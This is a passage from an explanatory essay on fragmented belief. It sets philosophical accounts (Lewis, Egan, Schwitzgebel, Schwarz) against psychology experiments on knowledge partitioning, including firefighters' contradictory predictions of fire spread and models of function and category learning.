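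Egan says that limits on the number of fragments could come from the actual organization of the mind or from the general principles we use to interpret people. He doesn't choose between them, and calls the question "open (and urgent)". So he states what an answer to the charge of triviality must do, but doesn't give one. Limiting the number of fragments also wouldn't resolve the gold tooth case.

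Norby's objection succeeds against theorists who claim only that people have fragments and that different ones are active at different times. Lewis claimed little more than that in his brief 1982 account. The objection is much weaker against theorists who specify in advance the circumstances in which different fragments are active and predict that many beliefs will come and go together.

### Juliet and in-between belief

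Even if a table predicts what someone will do, it may be wrong to say that the person believes what is in each row. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a white American philosophy professor called Juliet. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and forcefully. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. A good essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and her grading is biased in the same way. When she helps to hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, though her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

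One could say that Juliet believes in equality and that her other reactions are mere habits. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such automatic responses "aliefs" and distinguishes them from beliefs, which respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates how differently the two respond to evidence. People who start parking in a new lot may immediately walk the right way out of the office without thinking, while many liberals would be slow to change their considered opinion about race if the evidence turned against it. He is more tempted to say that Juliet really believes the races are unequal, but this ignores what she concludes whenever she thinks the question through.

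He also rejects the idea that she changes her mind from one situation to the next, because it leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. And she could have both reactions at once, for instance by undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He can fairly call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print a dissertation. To answer carefully, he would describe when it crashes. Similarly, he could tell someone choosing speakers for a debate that Juliet believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class deserves a different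 answer.

A careful description of when Juliet reacts in each way would look much like an access table. Elga and Rayo use her as an example of a divided mind, and Egan wonders how different the two approaches are. Schwitzgebel is wary of saying that one part of Juliet believes in equality and another part doesn't. That raises questions he calls "quicksand", such as how the parts would communicate and how many attitudes they would share.

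Schwitzgebel raises similar questions about stored beliefs in a later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). People could have a huge number of nearly equivalent representations of the same fact, and it is unclear which ones they have stored and which produced a particular action. This is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, but not for Elga and Rayo, who take no position on what the mind stores.

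Norby's complaint also applies to the in-between view, which describes Juliet's pattern of behavior without explaining it. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel accepts that his view leaves the causes open. He argues that we can call someone an extravert without supposing that a switch in their head is set to "E". The view is safer than fragmentation only because it predicts less. It gives no reason to expect the reactions on each side of a divided person to fit together.

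The best evidence for fragments over in-between belief would therefore be a person who draws new conclusions from each of two conflicting sets of beliefs. Suppose someone tells Lewis, as he gets off the train, that there is a bookshop due east of the station. If one set includes the belief that the tracks run north-south, he should set off at right angles to them. If he hears on Nassau Street that there is a bookshop due east of him, and the other set includes the belief that the street runs east-west, he should walk along it. The fragment theory predicts both walks, which an in-between view can describe only afterward.

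A similar test applies to Juliet. If her bias works like a belief, it should combine with other things she learns. For example, if she hears that a job requires exceptional intelligence, we would expect her to doubt the black applicants more than she would for a routine job. If the bias affects her first impressions but never her plans or inferences, the in-between description is better.

Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, gives mixed support to the idea of fragments. Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives toward it anyway on each of the next two days. He also allows no extra time for the journey, and persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop. His driving, timing and errands all fit the old route, as they would if a single out-of-date map guided them. But Schwitzgebel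 adds that Ben might have gone the right way if the car in front of him had turned, which suggests that such a map would not be a very stable fragment.

### Limits on processing

Other critics agree that people have information they can't use, but attribute this to how the mind processes information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* tries to show that such limits can exist without fragments. Its example is Stalnaker's three-component machine, which reports whether the sum of two numbers is even. One component registers whether the first number is even, but nothing the whole machine does depends on that, since it gives the same report for 2 and 4 as for 3 and 5. A fragment has to guide behavior in at least some situations, and this information never does, so the machine has inaccessible information without being fragmented.

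The argument shows that the two kinds of limit are different, but it doesn't apply to Lewis, whose conflicting beliefs each guided his actions in some situations. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also defines access in terms of conditions and purposes. A system has access to information for a given behavior in a given condition if it is disposed to make the behavior depend on that information in that condition. This is close to what an access table records, so the disagreement is over whether the information available in each condition forms a coherent whole that includes all its own consequences, as Elga and Rayo assume.

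Dropping that assumption avoids giving Lewis beliefs about the railroad that he may never have had. But something else must then determine which consequences he can use, and identifying it would require evidence about how people process information, such as how much effort different kinds of inference take. The paper leaves that to future work.

In July 2026 Schwarz gave a more specific reason to doubt that fragments are enough. He had explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, or 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always divisible by 3, only *a* + *b* matters. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and 12 is divisible by 3. His daughter already knew everything he told her, but she had never put it together.

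The same is true of the chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Schwarz observes that in a typical case of this kind, a person can combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this.

A little arithmetic shows why they have difficulty. Suppose, to simplify, that eight facts matter and that a player can combine any three of them but never four. A fragment includes everything that follows from its contents, so a fragment containing four of the facts would let the player combine all four. Each fragment can therefore contain at most three of them. Since the player can combine any three, every trio needs its own fragment, which makes (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 fragments.

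Elga and Rayo could generate all 56 rows from the single rule that people can use whatever follows from up to three facts they are attending to. That would keep the table systematic, but the explanation would come from the rule about attention rather than the table. The rule would also still imply that the player can use every consequence of those three facts, including any that are very hard to work out.

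Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieval. The mind stores information in many formats, and has to find what it needs and convert it into a form that suits the task. This can fail because the conversion is too hard or because the store is "poorly indexed". He would like a model that captures such failures without assuming details about how the mind works, but he is not sure one exists.

To tell fragments apart from a simple processing limit, researchers would have to vary the number of facts separately from the settings in which people use them. If only the limit matters, people should be better at combining facts when they have fewer of them, more time, or a pencil and paper, and changing rooms should make no difference. The strongest evidence for fragments would be someone who can combine seven or eight facts from one setting but can't combine two from different settings, even with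 plenty of time, until a reminder brings the two together.

Confident answers that conflict would also be evidence for fragments. When the machine in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* runs out of time, it stops without an answer, whereas Lewis had one answer on the street and a different one on the train. Schwarz's broader account could allow for this, because a mind that indexed its information by place might retrieve different facts in different places. But if the facts it retrieved in each place always formed a coherent picture, the index would divide the person's beliefs much as fragments do.

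## Firefighters and laboratory learners who apply contradictory rules

Norby challenged fragmentationists to specify in advance which beliefs a person will use in a given situation. Psychologists have come closest to doing so with experiments in which people predict how a fire will spread. These predictions have a right answer, and the experimenters can hold the wind and terrain constant, change an incidental detail, and see whether the prediction changes.

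They call this finding knowledge partitioning. On this view, a person's knowledge of a single subject can be divided into independent parcels, and the person answers from one parcel without consulting the others. A parcel is much like a philosopher's fragment, but it holds rules for one task instead of a whole picture of the world. The idea surprised people who study expertise, because most of them thought experts' knowledge was highly integrated.

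### The same fire under two descriptions

Fires spread most readily with the wind and up slopes. *Nature Of Severe Fire Events* (Sullivan, 2004) explains that a slope increases the exchange of heat between the flames and unburned fuel. A fire's speed roughly doubles with every 10 degrees of slope, so a fire climbs a 20-degree hill about four times as fast as it crosses flat ground.

If the wind blows uphill, wind and slope push the fire the same way and its direction is easy to predict. If the wind blows downhill, the two oppose each other, so the direction depends on the wind's strength. A light wind is too weak to overcome the slope and the fire still climbs, but a strong wind drives it downhill. The fire spreads most slowly at some wind speed in between, where the two effects balance.

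Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict the spread of simulated bushfires. In the first experiment, the experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope opposed each other. This result alone would not be evidence of divided knowledge, because weighing two opposing forces is harder than noticing that they agree. The experts may simply have combined the facts badly, as Schwarz did when he chose the worse chess move.

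The second experiment is harder to explain in that way. Lewandowsky and Kirsner now varied how they described the fire, and compared the experts with novices. Sometimes the fire was a back-burn, which is a fire that firefighters light themselves in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. At other times it was a fire to be controlled. The reason for lighting a fire makes no difference to the way it spreads, but it made a great difference to the experts' predictions:

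| Description of the fire | Experts' prediction for the same wind and slope |
|---|---|
| A back-burn | It will spread uphill, against the wind |
| A fire to be controlled | It will spread downhill, with the wind |

The experts predicted opposite directions for the fire under the two descriptions of the problem. One answer was right, so they evidently knew enough to solve the problem, yet they got it wrong under the other description. The wrong answer was probably the downhill one, because Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, had noted that expert firefighters sometimes underestimate the importance of terrain.

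A simple limit on processing would not produce this pattern. If weighing wind against slope were too hard for the experts, they should have hesitated or made the same mistake whatever the fire was called. Instead they had a definite answer each time, as Lewis did on the street and on the train.

The novices' predictions did not depend on the description, so the words "back-burn" and "to be controlled" do not by themselves suggest different directions. The experts must have brought something to the task that the novices lacked, probably their experience with the two kinds of fire. Firefighters light back-burns only when the wind is light, and the slope then usually determines where a fire goes. Most of the fires they have to control occur in strong winds, when the wind usually determines the direction. Years of such work could teach someone to think about slope when planning a back-burn and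 about wind when fighting a wildfire.

An invented example illustrates how well this habit could serve them. Suppose a firefighter deals with 100 fires on slopes with the wind blowing downhill. Fifty are back-burns, all in light winds. The other fifty are fires to be controlled, forty in strong winds and ten in light ones. For simplicity, suppose also that fire always spreads uphill in a light wind and downhill in a strong one.

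| Rule | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the wind | 40 |
| Always follow the slope | 60 |
| Follow the slope for back-burns and the wind for other fires | 90 |
| Compare the wind with the slope each time | 100 |

A firefighter who predicts by the kind of fire is right nine times out of ten without comparing the two forces. The mistakes all involve fires to be controlled in light winds, which the firefighter expects to run downhill but which climb instead. Lewandowsky and Kirsner exposed the habit by choosing conditions in which the usual connection between the kind of fire and the wind did not hold.

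This is a fairly good division by the standard that Egan applied to his two drivers in Baltimore, since it makes each piece of knowledge available where it is most often useful. But the rare mistake could be dangerous, because a crew that expects a fire to run downhill might wait above it. The division may also be avoidable. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that visual aids could help people learn a more integrated picture of how fires behave, and they proposed a computer display that would make the most important variables stand out.

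### Learning a curve in two halves

Nobody controlled how the firefighters had learned their trade, so it is impossible to say exactly what experience had taught them about each kind of fire. In *Simplified learning in complex situations*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) therefore taught non-experts a relationship from scratch. Their four experiments used function learning, in which people learn from examples, rather than from a formula, how one quantity depends on another. A learner might see a wind speed, predict how fast the fire will spread, and see the correct answer before going on to the next example.

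In the first two experiments, the relationship between wind speed and fire speed was a U-shaped curve, a simplified version of what happens on a hillside. With no wind, a fire climbs the slope quickly. As a downhill wind picks up, the fire slows until wind and slope balance at the bottom of the U. In stronger winds, the fire runs downhill, and its speed increases with the wind. The learners had to predict only the fire's speed, not its direction, so a single curve covered both uphill and downhill fires.

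Each example also carried one of two labels, which served as the context cue. Most examples on the falling half of the curve were labelled "back-burn", and most on the rising half were labelled "to be controlled". This matched the firefighters' experience, in which back-burns are associated with light winds. But wind speed alone determined the right answer, so a learner could have got every example right without looking at the labels.

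After training, people took a transfer test in which they made predictions for combinations of wind and label unlike those they had mostly practiced. The important cases were strong winds labeled "back-burn" and light winds labeled "to be controlled". Someone who had learned the whole curve should give the same answer for a given wind whatever its label, while someone who had learned a separate rule for each label should extend that rule to winds for which it is badly wrong.

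The second pattern is the one that appeared. The label guided people's predictions, and identical wind speeds received contradictory answers.

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang also trained control groups on only one half of the curve and tested them on the other. People who have seen only the falling half have no way to know that the curve turns upward, so they can do little except continue it. People who had learned both halves under different labels made much the same predictions as these control groups. When they saw a strong wind labeled "back-burn", they answered as if they had never learned what strong winds do, although they had practiced with strong winds under the other label.

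People's answers closely matched those of the control groups, which suggests that the rule for one label had almost no influence on predictions under the other. A difference between two averages could not have shown this, because a label might have shifted people's answers up or down while they still drew on everything they knew. In that case, their answers should have fallen between those of the control group and the true curve.

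### Two lines and one wind speed

A worked example shows how two fairly accurate rules can lead to such different answers. The numbers are invented. Let *x* be the strength of the downhill wind, from 0 to 12, and let the speed of the fire be

*y* = (*x* − 6)² + 50.

The fire is slowest when *x* is 6, where *y* is 50. At either end, where *x* is 0 or 12, *y* is 86. Now suppose that a learner replaces each half of the curve with the straight line that fits it best (the one with the smallest average squared error). For the falling half, from 0 to 6, that line is

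*y* = 80 − 6*x*,

and for the rising half, from 6 to 12, it is

*y* = 8 + 6*x*.

Each line is never more than 6 units away from the curve on its own half, so a learner who used each line with its usual label would do well throughout the training. The transfer test separates the two lines:

| Wind *x* | True speed | Answer with the label "back-burn" (falling line) | Answer with the label "to be controlled" (rising line) |
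|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 68 | 20 |
| 6 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 66 | 20 | 68 |

When the wind is 10, the learner predicts a speed of 68 for a fire to be controlled, which is almost right, and 20 for a back-burn, which is less than a third of the true speed. If the wind rose from 10 to 11, the learner's two rules would raise the predicted speed by 6 for a fire to be controlled and lower it by 6 for a back-burn.

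In this example, a learner who partially integrated the rules by giving equal weight to the whole curve and the falling line would answer (66 + 20) / 2 = 43 for a back-burn in a wind of 10. Researchers have to look at individuals to detect this, because a group would also average 43 if half of it answered 66 and the other half 20. Harris and Minda (2005) point out in *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts* that the predictions in the 2002 experiments fell into distinct clusters, which some leading computer models of function learning could not reproduce.

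The straight lines are a simplification. In *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts* (2007), Proulx, Hélie and colleagues repeated the firefighting task with variations and found that some people divided the problem into parts but used a curved rule within a part. They attribute this to difficulty in judging where the bottom of the U lies. In their second study, which had more training sessions, people seemed to stop dividing the problem into straight lines as they practiced.

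These learners pass a test that the cases of Juliet and Ben, Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between belief, left unresolved. Each of a learner's two rules predicts how the learner will respond to a wind they have not seen before under a given label, and one or two answers would be enough to show which rule they were using. We could not predict that response from an in-between description, on which the person acts partly like someone who believes that wind speeds up fires and partly like someone who believes that it slows them down. A row in an access table is justified because it lets us predict new responses from so few answers.

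The result is hard to reconcile with Hoek's view that beliefs are answers to questions, because how fast a fire will spread in a given wind is the same question under both labels.

### Falling lines and rising lines

A U-shaped curve has an obvious place to divide it, but the straight lines used in the third and fourth experiments do not. People still partitioned their knowledge by label in the third experiment, where the quantity they had to predict fell steadily as the other quantity rose. They did not do so in the fourth, where both quantities rose together steadily.

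People can divide a straight line into contradictory parts only if they learn at least one half imperfectly. Both halves follow the same rule, so a person who learned each half perfectly would give the same answers under both labels. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = 100 − 5*x*, with *x* running from 0 to 20, and a learner gets the average height of each half right but underestimates how steeply the line falls. With a slope of −2 instead of −5, the rule for the left half becomes *y* = 85 − 2*x* and the rule for the right half becomes *y* = 55 − 2*x*. When *x* is 15, the learner answers 55 under the left half's label and 25, which is correct, under the right half's label.

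People are more likely to make such mistakes with a falling line. According to Harris and Minda's summary of earlier research, straight lines are easier to learn than curves, and increasing relationships are easier than decreasing ones. People seem to start these tasks expecting one quantity to increase with the other. When they are right, one rule fits the examples from the start and they have no reason to look for a second. A falling line contradicts that expectation, and a label that marks off part of the problem gives the learner something smaller to master. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang regard partitioning as a way to simplify a difficult task.

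However, the rising line is weaker evidence than it seems. If people had learned each half of it separately and accurately, they would have had two copies of one rule and made the same predictions as someone with a single copy, so the predictions alone cannot show whether they had one copy or two. The difference matters a great deal to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who think of fragments as structures in memory, but not to Elga and Rayo, for whom two rules that always give the same answers do not need separate rows.

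### Was the label a reasonable clue?

Perhaps the learners took the label to be information about the fire, rather than dividing their knowledge into separate parts. Either "back-burn" or "to be controlled" appeared on the screen in every trial, and most participants in a psychology experiment would assume that the label was there for a reason.

The label is an excellent guide to whether more wind will make the fire faster or slower, which is very useful to someone who is still learning. But in the worked example, the label alone doesn't indicate how fast the fire is, because both halves of the curve cover the same range of speeds, from 50 to 86. It also adds nothing for someone who knows the wind speed and the whole curve.

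Navarro (2010), in *Learning the context of a category*, argues that an intelligent learner has reason to suspect that context matters if it changes systematically along with the examples, but should ignore it if it is random. People behaved accordingly in an experiment on sorting shapes into categories. Some partitioned their knowledge when the context was systematic, but nobody did when the experimenters assigned it at random.

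If this is right, the learners may have had one consistent belief, that wind slows back-burns and speeds up fires to be controlled. The belief is false, but it is true in many possible worlds, so the unified model can represent it with a single set of worlds. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, by contrast, could not all be true in any possible world.

The match with the control groups does not rule out this objection. Someone who thinks back-burns follow their own law has no reason to consult what they know about other fires, so they would make the same predictions as someone who had seen only back-burns. The random contexts do not rule it out either. When labels are random, the examples under each label come from the whole range, so dividing the task by label would not make it simpler. We should therefore expect people to ignore random labels under either explanation.

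The fourth experiment looks like a more promising reply to the objection. Labels matched parts of the rising line as systematically as they matched parts of the falling line, so people who used every systematic cue should have used both. But if people had used the labels on the rising line, they might have learned two rules that agreed, and their predictions would have been the same as if they had ignored the labels. A defender of the objection could also say that a sensible learner stops looking for clues once a simple rule explains everything.

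Other results fit the objection better. When Proulx and colleagues added irrelevant information to the test display, a smaller proportion of people partitioned their knowledge. A label looks more like a hint when it is alone on the screen than when it appears among other details. But the extra details may have drawn attention away from the label, and a fragment of knowledge that is retrieved only in response to a cue won't be retrieved if the person doesn't notice the cue.

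Learners also disagreed about whether the context mattered. Little and Lewandowsky (2006), in *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning*, had people learn how the shading of a figure affected the chance that it belonged to one of two categories, while its color served as an irrelevant context cue. In one experiment, 9 of the 19 people who learned the task accurately used opposite rules for the two colors, so that darker shading counted toward a category in one color and against it in the other. The other 10 ignored the color. In a second experiment, the 12 successful learners split evenly between these approaches. Both groups had learned the training examples well, so the examples were compatible with either approach, and reasonable people could have guessed differently.

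The objection is a good one for the laboratory learners. The experiments show that people can learn two rules that give opposite answers for the same input, and that a label can determine which rule they use, but not that these learners would have recognized their answers as contradictory.

The objection is weaker for the firefighters. They already knew what a back-burn was, so they did not have to work out what the label meant. If asked whether a fire spreads differently because a firefighter lit it, they would presumably have said no. The description could still have suggested conditions that the simulation left out, such as the size of the fire or a likely change in the wind. But the experts knew the wind and the slope, and any such suggestion would have had to be strong enough to reverse their prediction of the fire's direction. The description also led them to a wrong answer in one of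 the two cases, on a subject whose physics is well understood.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by showing people the same fire under both labels at once and asking for both predictions. People who believe there are two kinds of fire with different laws should calmly give two answers and explain the difference. The conflict should surprise people whose knowledge is divided and make them want to change one of the answers, as Lewis did when he finally thought about the street, the railroad and the angle between them together. The firefighters would probably be surprised, but many of the laboratory learners might not be.

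## How people come to keep rules apart, and when they stop

Many of the laboratory learners split the fire curve in two without being told to. The best-known explanation is that people have several competing simple rules for answering each question, and gradually learn which rule to trust in which circumstances. If so, ordinary learning from mistakes can produce divided knowledge.

### Competing lines

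In *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke turned this idea into a computer model called POLE. Each "expert" in the model is a straight line that converts a wind speed into a predicted fire speed. A second component, the gate, scores each line for the case at hand, and the model's prediction usually comes from a line with a high score.

Harris and Minda built a simpler model on the same plan, and its equations show how the parts fit together. For a wind of strength *x*, line *k* predicts

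O_k = w_k·x − b_k,

where w_k is the slope of the line and b_k sets its height. If the gate gives line *k* a score of G_k, the probability of answering from that line is

p_k = exp(φG_k) / [exp(φG₁) + exp(φG₂) + …].

The number φ controls how closely the choice follows the scores. If φ is 0, every line is equally likely to be chosen, and if φ is very large, the line with the top score is nearly always chosen.

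The scores depend on stored examples. Let a_j be the similarity between the present fire and stored example *j*, counting both wind and label, and let g_kj be the strength of the link from that example to line *k*. The score G_k is the sum of g_kj·a_j over all the examples. Once the correct answer T appears, feedback changes the lines and the gate (leaving out some refinements):

- change in w_k = learning rate × (T − O_k) × p_k × x
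- change in g_kj = learning rate × (T′_k − G_k) × a_j

Here T′_k is a target for the gate. It is close to 1 if line *k*'s error was small compared with the other lines' errors, and close to 0 if it was large.

The p_k in the first rule helps keep the lines apart. A line that the gate was unlikely to choose hardly changes, so back-burns mostly correct the line that already handles them. Harris and Minda, however, describe the lines in POLE itself as fixed and very numerous, so that only the gate learns.

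The two invented lines in the fire example are 80 − 6*x* and 8 + 6*x*. For a fire to be controlled in a wind of 10, the true speed is 66. The falling line gives 20 and the rising line 68, so feedback strengthens the link between fires like this one and the rising line. Now suppose the same wind appears with the label "back-burn", the falling line's score is higher by 2, and φ is 1. The model chooses the falling line with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, so it usually answers 20 and sometimes 68, but never their weighted average of about 26.

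The model thus predicts that one person who repeatedly meets the same fire will give answers that fall into separate clusters. Three experiments by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke supported this. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports that people answered as if several overlapping lines were true. They had no label for choosing between the lines, and they answered this way even when a single curve would have explained the examples.

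The absence of a label here partly answers the worry that the earlier learners took the label as a hint about the fire. But people may still suspect a hidden cause. Lucas and colleagues mention hybrid cars, some of which respond differently to the accelerator depending on whether the combustion engine is running. A driver who can't tell whether the engine is running might alternate between two predictions without contradicting themselves. The result is also hard to fit into an access table, because the answer changes while the question and the surroundings stay the same. The access condition would have to be something inside the person.

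Most rival models cannot produce the clusters, because a model that fits one function to the examples gives only one answer for each wind, as do the standard models that answer by similarity to past cases. In the review by Lucas and colleagues, POLE was the only existing model that matched the clustered answers, though its predictions for values outside the training range differed from people's. Harris and Minda reported that, even with part of the original program, Harris could not get a new version of POLE to reproduce the published results without radically changing its settings. In *Discontinuities in function learning*, Anderson and Seow question the assumption that such learning is gradual, and contrast that assumption with Brehmer's 1974 theory that people first search for a suitable rule by testing hypotheses.

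### Why stored examples were not enough

In *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) tested whether people have separate rules or simply treat each new case like the most similar cases they remember. People had to sort figures into two categories. Each figure was a rectangle with a vertical bar inside, and its category depended on the rectangle's height and the bar's distance from the left edge.

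In simplified numbers, let *d* be the height minus that distance. A figure belongs to category A if *d* is between −200 and 200, and otherwise to category B. During training, figures near the upper limit are red and figures near the lower limit are green. Half the figures of each color are As, so color alone says nothing about the category, but it does indicate which limit matters. Someone could get through training with two partial rules: a red figure is an A if *d* is below 200, and a green figure is an A if *d* is above −200. The rules come apart on new figures:

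| *d* | Correct category | Answer if red | Answer if green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | B | B | A |
| 0 | A | A | A |
| −400 | B | A | B |

Many participants sorted new figures by partial rules of this kind. Their demonstrated knowledge about one color had no apparent effect on the rule they used for the other.

ALCOVE, a leading model based on stored examples, could not reproduce this. It compares each new figure with remembered ones and learns how much attention to give each feature. Navarro traces the failure to how it learns attention, which it adjusts only to improve its category predictions. Color doesn't improve them, so the model learns to ignore color and gives a figure the same answer in red as in green. If it had attended strongly to color, it would have compared a green figure at *d* = 400 mainly with other green figures, the nearest of which are As, and given the partitioners'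 answer. The experiment therefore counts against ALCOVE's account of attention more than against the idea that people categorize by comparing with stored examples.

A model called ATRIUM, which combines rules with stored examples, fitted the results well by linking a different rule to each color. But Navarro points out that Yang and Lewandowsky had to give it two rule components at the start. The model therefore learned when to use each rule, but it did not learn to have two.

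### Learning whether the context matters

Navarro's own model has no ready-made division. It sorts examples into clusters whose members resemble one another in their features, category and color, and it can add clusters as it goes. Suppose a cluster has *n* members, *m* of them green. The model's probability that the next member will be green is

(m + γ) / (n + 2γ),

where γ expresses how willing the model is to mix colors. For a cluster of ten red figures and no green ones, this is about 1 percent if γ is 0.1, and 33 percent if γ is 10. With a small γ the model therefore keeps the red As apart from the green As, which makes four clusters in all, and it answers differently for the two colors. With a large γ the As merge into one cluster and color stops mattering.

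In the hierarchical version, the model also infers γ from the examples, starting from a value that favors neither arrangement. When color varied systematically, the model put 97 percent of its probability on the four-cluster arrangement or one very close to it. When color was random, it put 57 percent on the three-cluster arrangement. So the same model with the same settings can learn to divide one task and not another.

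But the model wrongly predicts how people differ. It learned less about γ from random colors than from systematic ones, so it predicted more disagreement between people when the colors were random. But everyone ignored random colors, and people disagreed only about systematic ones. Navarro concludes that people start with a strong bias toward applying what they learn everywhere. On that view, keeping knowledge apart is the exception and requires evidence. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke had assumed nearly the opposite, that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex.

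Proulx and colleagues varied the firefighting task and reached a position in between. Because some people used curved rules and a busier display reduced partitioning, the researchers concluded that a mixture of competing rules adequately models human learning, but that people's rules are less straight, and partitioning less widespread, than POLE predicts.

### How many people divide a task

In Little and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the successful learners used opposite rules for two colors. The proportion was lower when Lewandowsky's laboratory returned to the category task in 2006. Of 100 people who learned it, only 14 used a separate partial rule for each color. Another 17 did so for one color but not the other, 58 applied both limits regardless of color, and 11 followed no recognizable strategy. So most of these learners behaved as the unified model predicts, although the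 group averages still showed an effect of color.

The 2006 experiments tested what kinds of task people divide. One possibility was that they divide only rules they can easily put into words, such as "A if it is taller than it is wide". Another was that the features must be separable, meaning that people can attend to one and ignore the other. The size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it are separable, but the height and width of a plain rectangle are hard to perceive independently.

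Neither property was necessary. Color affected how people sorted circles with lines, rectangles with bars, and irregular wavy shapes, but not plain rectangles, which they learned to sort much faster than the rest. Tilting the rectangles by 10 degrees changed little. But when the experimenters also made the category boundaries slope down instead of up, learning became harder and color began to affect sorting.

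The rectangle results, like the 2002 results with falling and rising lines, suggest that people divide a task when it is difficult. The rectangle evidence is weak, though, because only 13 people learned the harder version, 3 of them partitioned completely, and the result was on the border of statistical significance. Lucas and colleagues built a preference for rising lines into their own model. Before any examples, the model gives a rising line eight times the probability of a falling one and eighty times that of a quadratic curve.

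Partitioning is also not a fixed trait of the people who do it. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people predict the position of a target that moved in a regular wave, while a context cue changed either systematically or at random. When the cue changed systematically, some people came to rely on it and others used what they knew about the wave. But the same person could rely on the cue in one test and ignore it in the next. Such a person seems to have both a rule for the whole task and rules for its parts, which is hard to reconcile with a single settled division of memory. A model based on learned associations fitted these answers better than one based on rules, so ATRIUM's success with colored figures does not settle how people store what they have learned.

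### Showing people a better rule

Firefighters who predict a fire's direction from its type have also been taught the physics, which they can use instead. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, investigated whether people drop a convenient rule when shown a better one. Sixty students learned to use the wind, the slope and a label for the type of fire to predict whether fires would run uphill or downhill. The label alone correctly predicted 12 of the 16 training fires. Students could get the other four right by memorizing them or by working out how wind and slope combine.

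Some students saw a diagram that made the physics easier to grasp. It showed that a fire spreads toward whichever side its flames lean closest to the ground, whether because of the wind or because the ground rises. One group had the diagram from the start, another received it halfway through, and a third never saw it. The telling cases were new fires for which the label suggested the wrong direction:

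| Group | Correct on these fires at the halfway test | Correct at the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the diagram | 18% | 28% |
| Saw it from the start | 45% | 38% |
| Saw it only after the halfway test | 15% | 28% |

The diagram helped only the people who had it from the beginning. Those who received it later did no better at the end than those who never saw it. The percentages are rough because each person judged only two such fires per test, but a third experiment with many more test fires confirmed that having the diagram early helped. Seventeen of the 30 students who began with it came closest to the correct rule, compared with 7 of the 30 without it.

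A second experiment replaced the diagram with a display that calculated the angle of the flames for each fire. Students got about 95 percent of the training fires right while they could see the display. When it disappeared for the test, those who had already learned the label rule went back to using that rule.

Lewandowsky and colleagues explain this by blocking, a well-known effect in which something already learned prevents people from learning about a new cue. In the theory they draw on, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, the change in the strength of a cue is

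learning rate × (actual outcome − outcome predicted by all the cues together).

A rule that usually works leaves few errors from which to learn a better one. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. If nothing yet predicts the outcome, a new cue gains 0.2 in strength on its first appearance. If the label already predicts the outcome with a strength of 0.9, the new cue gains only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

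By the final test, the group that had started with the diagram no longer differed reliably from the others and seemed to be shifting toward the label rule. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that firefighters may likewise move from the physics they are taught to a shortcut they learn on the job. But the experiment's design encouraged the shift, because the experimenters left out the exceptions at the start of each half of training, so the label was always right then.

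These students also differed from the learners who partitioned the fire curve because they could use the label as a single shortcut, with back-burns going uphill and other fires downhill, and so did not need two rules about wind. Blocking should still protect a division between two rules, because the gate in Harris and Minda's model also changes in response to errors, and two rules that each work well in their usual context produce few errors.

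Later experiments found conditions under which people do reorganize what they know. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies, in *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, argue from three experiments that learners must be dissatisfied with their current knowledge and have a usable alternative. The students who got the diagram late had an alternative but little reason to be dissatisfied, since they were already getting most of the training fires right.

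A familiar alternative can make the switch much easier. In *Ad hoc category restructuring*, people learned to sort words into groups that seemed arbitrary but in fact matched categories made up for a purpose, like "things to save from a burning house". When the experimenters revealed the categories at the end of training, people stopped using what they had learned in the experiment and sorted by the categories instead. They already had the knowledge they needed and only had to be told that it applied.

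The ability to reorganize rules might also depend on working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. If reorganizing requires comparing two rules at once, people with more working memory should find it easier. Sewell and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Attention and Working Memory Capacity*, noted that researchers had not established how attention in learning relates to attention in working memory.

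These results suggest having firefighters practice on unusual cases, such as controlling a fire in a light wind, with the diagram at hand. Their usual shortcut would then fail often enough to make them dissatisfied with it, and the diagram would give them an alternative.

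## Contradictory knowledge of streets, cities and directions

Lewis's contradictory beliefs, unlike the firefighters', were about the layout of a town he knew well. Psychologists have studied such knowledge for decades by asking people to point toward, walk to or draw the way to places they cannot see. People are often inconsistent, but it is harder to find someone who, like Lewis, has one definite answer in one place and a conflicting answer in another.

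### Maps and collages

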